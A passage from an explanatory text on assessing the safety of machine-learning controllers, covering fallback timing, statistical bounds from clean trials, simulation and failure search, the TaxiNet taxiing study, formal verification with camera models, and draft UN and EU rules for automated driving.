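| Filter A | 2 | 170 |
| Filter B | 0 | 9 |

Filter B has the best collision record, but it blocked at least 167 trips that would have been safe without it. This failure shows up as a large drop in completed trips. The collision count does not reveal it, because a vehicle that never moved would do just as well on that measure. Wang and colleagues advise against combining safety and task success into one score with arbitrary weights, since the weights could make either filter look better.

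### Testing the fallback by itself

The assessor switches off the main controller and starts the fallback from many states near the edge of the region where the fallback is supposed to work. The assessor then measures how often it reaches a safe state and counts any failure inside the claimed region against it.

The fallback also has to take over in time. Wang and colleagues distinguish detection latency, the time from the start of the hazard to the alarm, from intervention latency, the time from the alarm until the fallback takes effect. The calculation for the car approaching an obstacle at 15.9 m/s allowed 0.3 seconds for detection. If the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond, the car travels 8 metres before it begins to slow, and hits the obstacle at about 5.7 m/s. A test that started with the brakes already on would leave out the delay that causes this collision.

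Some failures can disable the controller and its fallback together, as mud on a camera lens could if both depend on that camera. The assessor should therefore cover the camera, delay the alarm and disconnect the backup computer in turn. Software updates also require new tests, because a new dynamics model can invalidate the filter's margins even if the machine performs its task as well as before.

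### How little a clean record proves

Suppose the machine completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1% per trial

About one in twenty machines with a 1% failure rate would pass this test. After n clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million.

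The trials must also be independent. If a car makes ten runs on each of 30 roads, and the road alone determines whether it crashes, the 300 runs contain only 30 independent results. The upper bound is then 9.5%, and it applies to roads like those in the test.

Repeating the test until the machine passes also weakens the evidence. Suppose engineers modify the software after each failure and start a new series of 300 trials, but the failure rate stays at 1%. Within ten attempts, they have about a 40% chance of getting at least one series with no failures. The assessor should therefore ask for the results of every series.

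The smallest margin recorded during testing provides information that a count of failures leaves out. A car that stayed at least 2 metres from every obstacle and one that once came within 2 centimetres both had no collisions, but the second is more concerning. But estimating a collision rate from these distances requires an assumption about how often even smaller ones occur.

### Simulation and deliberate search

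A simulator can make it practical to run 30,000 trials without risking injury, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulated machine. If the simulator omits a 0.2-second brake delay, it underestimates every stopping distance from 17.3 m/s by about 3.5 metres, and extra runs will not reveal the error. Engineers have to compare the simulator with physical recordings, especially for the quantities in the safety criterion. Realistic images do not correct errors in simulated braking. A simulator built from the controller's own learned model would also repeat that model's mistakes.

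Most random trials test easy conditions. A search program can find failures faster by using the margin as a guide. In cross-entropy sampling, for example, the program simulates a batch of conditions, selects those with the lowest margins, makes similar conditions more likely in the next batch, and repeats. Because the program favors difficult conditions, the share of failures it finds is not an estimate of the failure rate in normal use. To estimate that rate, the assessor must weight each result by how often its conditions occur in normal use, relative to how often the search chose them.

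The search can vary only the conditions its designers included. If they left out other vehicles, for example, it cannot find a collision with one.

### The taxiing aircraft

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched for failures in TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance and angle from the centreline from an image taken by a camera on the right wing. A hand-written controller then calculates the steering angle. Boeing initially did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they did not know where there might be gaps in the training data.

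Each test ran for 30 seconds in a flight simulator. The researchers varied the clouds, the rain and the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline, up to 2,000 metres along the runway and up to 30 degrees off course.

Boeing's requirement was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Since many runs started further away, the researchers gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres, after which it had to stay there. The margin of a run is therefore the smallest value of

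1.5 − distance from the centreline in metres

between the 10th and the 30th second. This margin ignores what happens in the first 10 seconds, so it makes sense that the researchers also counted how often the aircraft left the runway.

In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the criterion 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. The researchers then plotted the margin against each condition. TaxiNet did badly in dim early-morning light. The aircraft also veered off the runway around an intersection, where the crossing runway hid the centreline and edge markings.

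Some failures on clear afternoons were harder to explain because the light was good. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic results disappeared, which is strong evidence that the shadow had caused them. They also reran the failures using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. Every run then met the criterion, so the failures came from the network's estimates rather than the steering controller.

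They trained new networks on the same number of images as the original.

| Training images | Met the criterion | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New set, chosen at random from the test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, spread more evenly over those conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, with extra images from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

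Most of the improvement came from the more varied images. Emphasizing the diagnosed locations added three or four percentage points, but that network did worse than the other two new ones on the rest of the runway. Adding failure images to an existing set worked even less well. Further training with 20% more general images raised the 82% network to 85%, while the same number of intersection images lowered it to 73%. A designer who finds a failure therefore cannot assume that adding examples of it will make the system safer.

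The researchers also ran a cross-entropy search on the 82% network. After about 1,200 runs, it was drawing 79% of its starting points from between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, compared with 10% in the random tests. If the other conditions were unchanged, each failure from that range should count as 0.10/0.79, or about 0.13, of a failure when estimating the overall failure rate.

The final 86% success rate is good evidence of improvement, but weak evidence about performance at other airports, because the training images and the tests came from the same runway and simulator. Fremont and colleagues consider a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy. *SAVER* (2024) tested a version of TaxiNet with noise in the images. An aircraft that started 5 metres off the centreline and taxied for 100 metres had less than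 a 90% chance of getting within 1 metre of it.

These failures would also make a useful test for an uncertainty estimate. The estimate should rise in dim light, near the intersection and when the shadow appears, and it should do so early enough for a fallback to stop the aircraft.

### What a proof adds to a safety case

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's guide to draft UN rules, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. A mathematical proof can support part of that argument by covering every state in a region, which testing cannot do when the region contains infinitely many. But the proof applies only to the mathematical model.

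In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tried to prove that a simulated car with a camera would stop before an obstacle. They divided distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. For each cell, their program first simulated many starting states to look for a collision. If it found none, it calculated limits on all the images that a model of the camera could produce, the resulting braking commands and the car's next states, then repeated this for later steps. A cell passed if no state within those limits violated the specification.

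With an older model of a greyscale camera, the program proved 6,536 cells safe and found a collision in each of the other 3,464. Many of those collisions are not the controller's fault, because even full braking, which slows this car by 7.9 m/s², cannot stop it in time from almost a third of the states on the grid.

The strength of the result depends on how closely the camera model matches a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues compared images from two models with those from a driving simulator, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. The older greyscale model scored 0.45, and their own colour model scored 0.82. The proof is complete only for the greyscale model. With the colour model, the program had proved only 4,677 cells safe and left 1,825 undecided, nearly all of which it had not yet analysed. Even the colour model imitates a simulator, and no theorem limits how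 far its images differ from those of a real camera.

The network that estimates distance involved a similar trade-off. For the colour camera, the researchers used a type of network that was easier to verify than the one in the original benchmark, but its average error in their comparison was 0.38 metres, against 0.17 metres for the original.

The assumptions of a proof therefore need their own evidence.

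| Assumption | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The criterion includes every relevant harm | Accident records and independent hazard reviews |
| Real errors stay within the disturbance bound | Coverage measured while the controller acts |
| The model of the camera is accurate | Comparison with images from the real camera |
| The fallback takes effect in time | Timed tests on the real machine |

Weak evidence for a theorem's assumptions can add more to the bound on risk than the theorem's own limit does. Suppose a theorem limits the risk of failure to 0.1% if its assumptions hold, and engineers think there is a 5% chance that one of them is false. If they don't know how likely failure would be in that case, they can claim only that the total risk is at most 5.1%. Improving the theorem's limit to 0.01% would lower that total by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while better evidence for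 the assumptions could lower it much further.

### Certification and current rules

Tambon and colleagues define certification as written assurance from a third party that a product meets specified requirements. They argued in 2021 that most existing standards did not suit machine learning because they were written for programs whose rules people write. DO-178C, for example, includes a requirement to test the conditions that contribute to each decision in airborne software. That suits a hand-written rule such as "sound the alarm if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up". A neural network's behaviour depends on learned weights, so a few images can exercise all of its code without revealing that it fails when a shadow appears. By 2021, the European aviation regulator had published a first concept paper with guidance on some machine learning applications.

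A UN forum adopted Regulation 185 on automated driving systems in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations. It will enter into force for every party to the underlying agreement that has not objected or opted out, according to an official United Nations notice (2026). In a meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted the regulation said the draft relied more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

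According to UN News (2026), manufacturers need an audited safety management system that covers the product's whole life, and their test environments, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria. A 2022 EU regulation, available on EUR-Lex, requires manufacturers to document that a system is free of unreasonable safety risks and sets criteria for judging virtual test results.

The UN has drafted a parallel Global Technical Regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the draft requires testing in simulation, on tracks and in the real world, a safety case, and monitoring after deployment. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, asked for public comments on the draft to help the government decide its position.

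Draft guidance for both sets of UN rules, described by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), covers the operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated system is designed to drive. An uncertainty estimate could support the part of a safety case that covers this domain. If a manufacturer excludes icy roads, its controller can assume stronger braking, but the car then has to recognize ice before it needs to stop. An uncertainty alarm might do this, and the manufacturer would need evidence that the alarm works on real ice, including how often it misses ice and how early it responds.

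Monitoring in service can also provide far more trials than testing before sale. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each making ten trips a day, completes 3 million trips in 300 days. If the trips were independent and none had a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in a million per trip. But by then the public would have been exposed to the risk for most of a year, and a software update during that time could make the earlier trips poor evidence about the current version.
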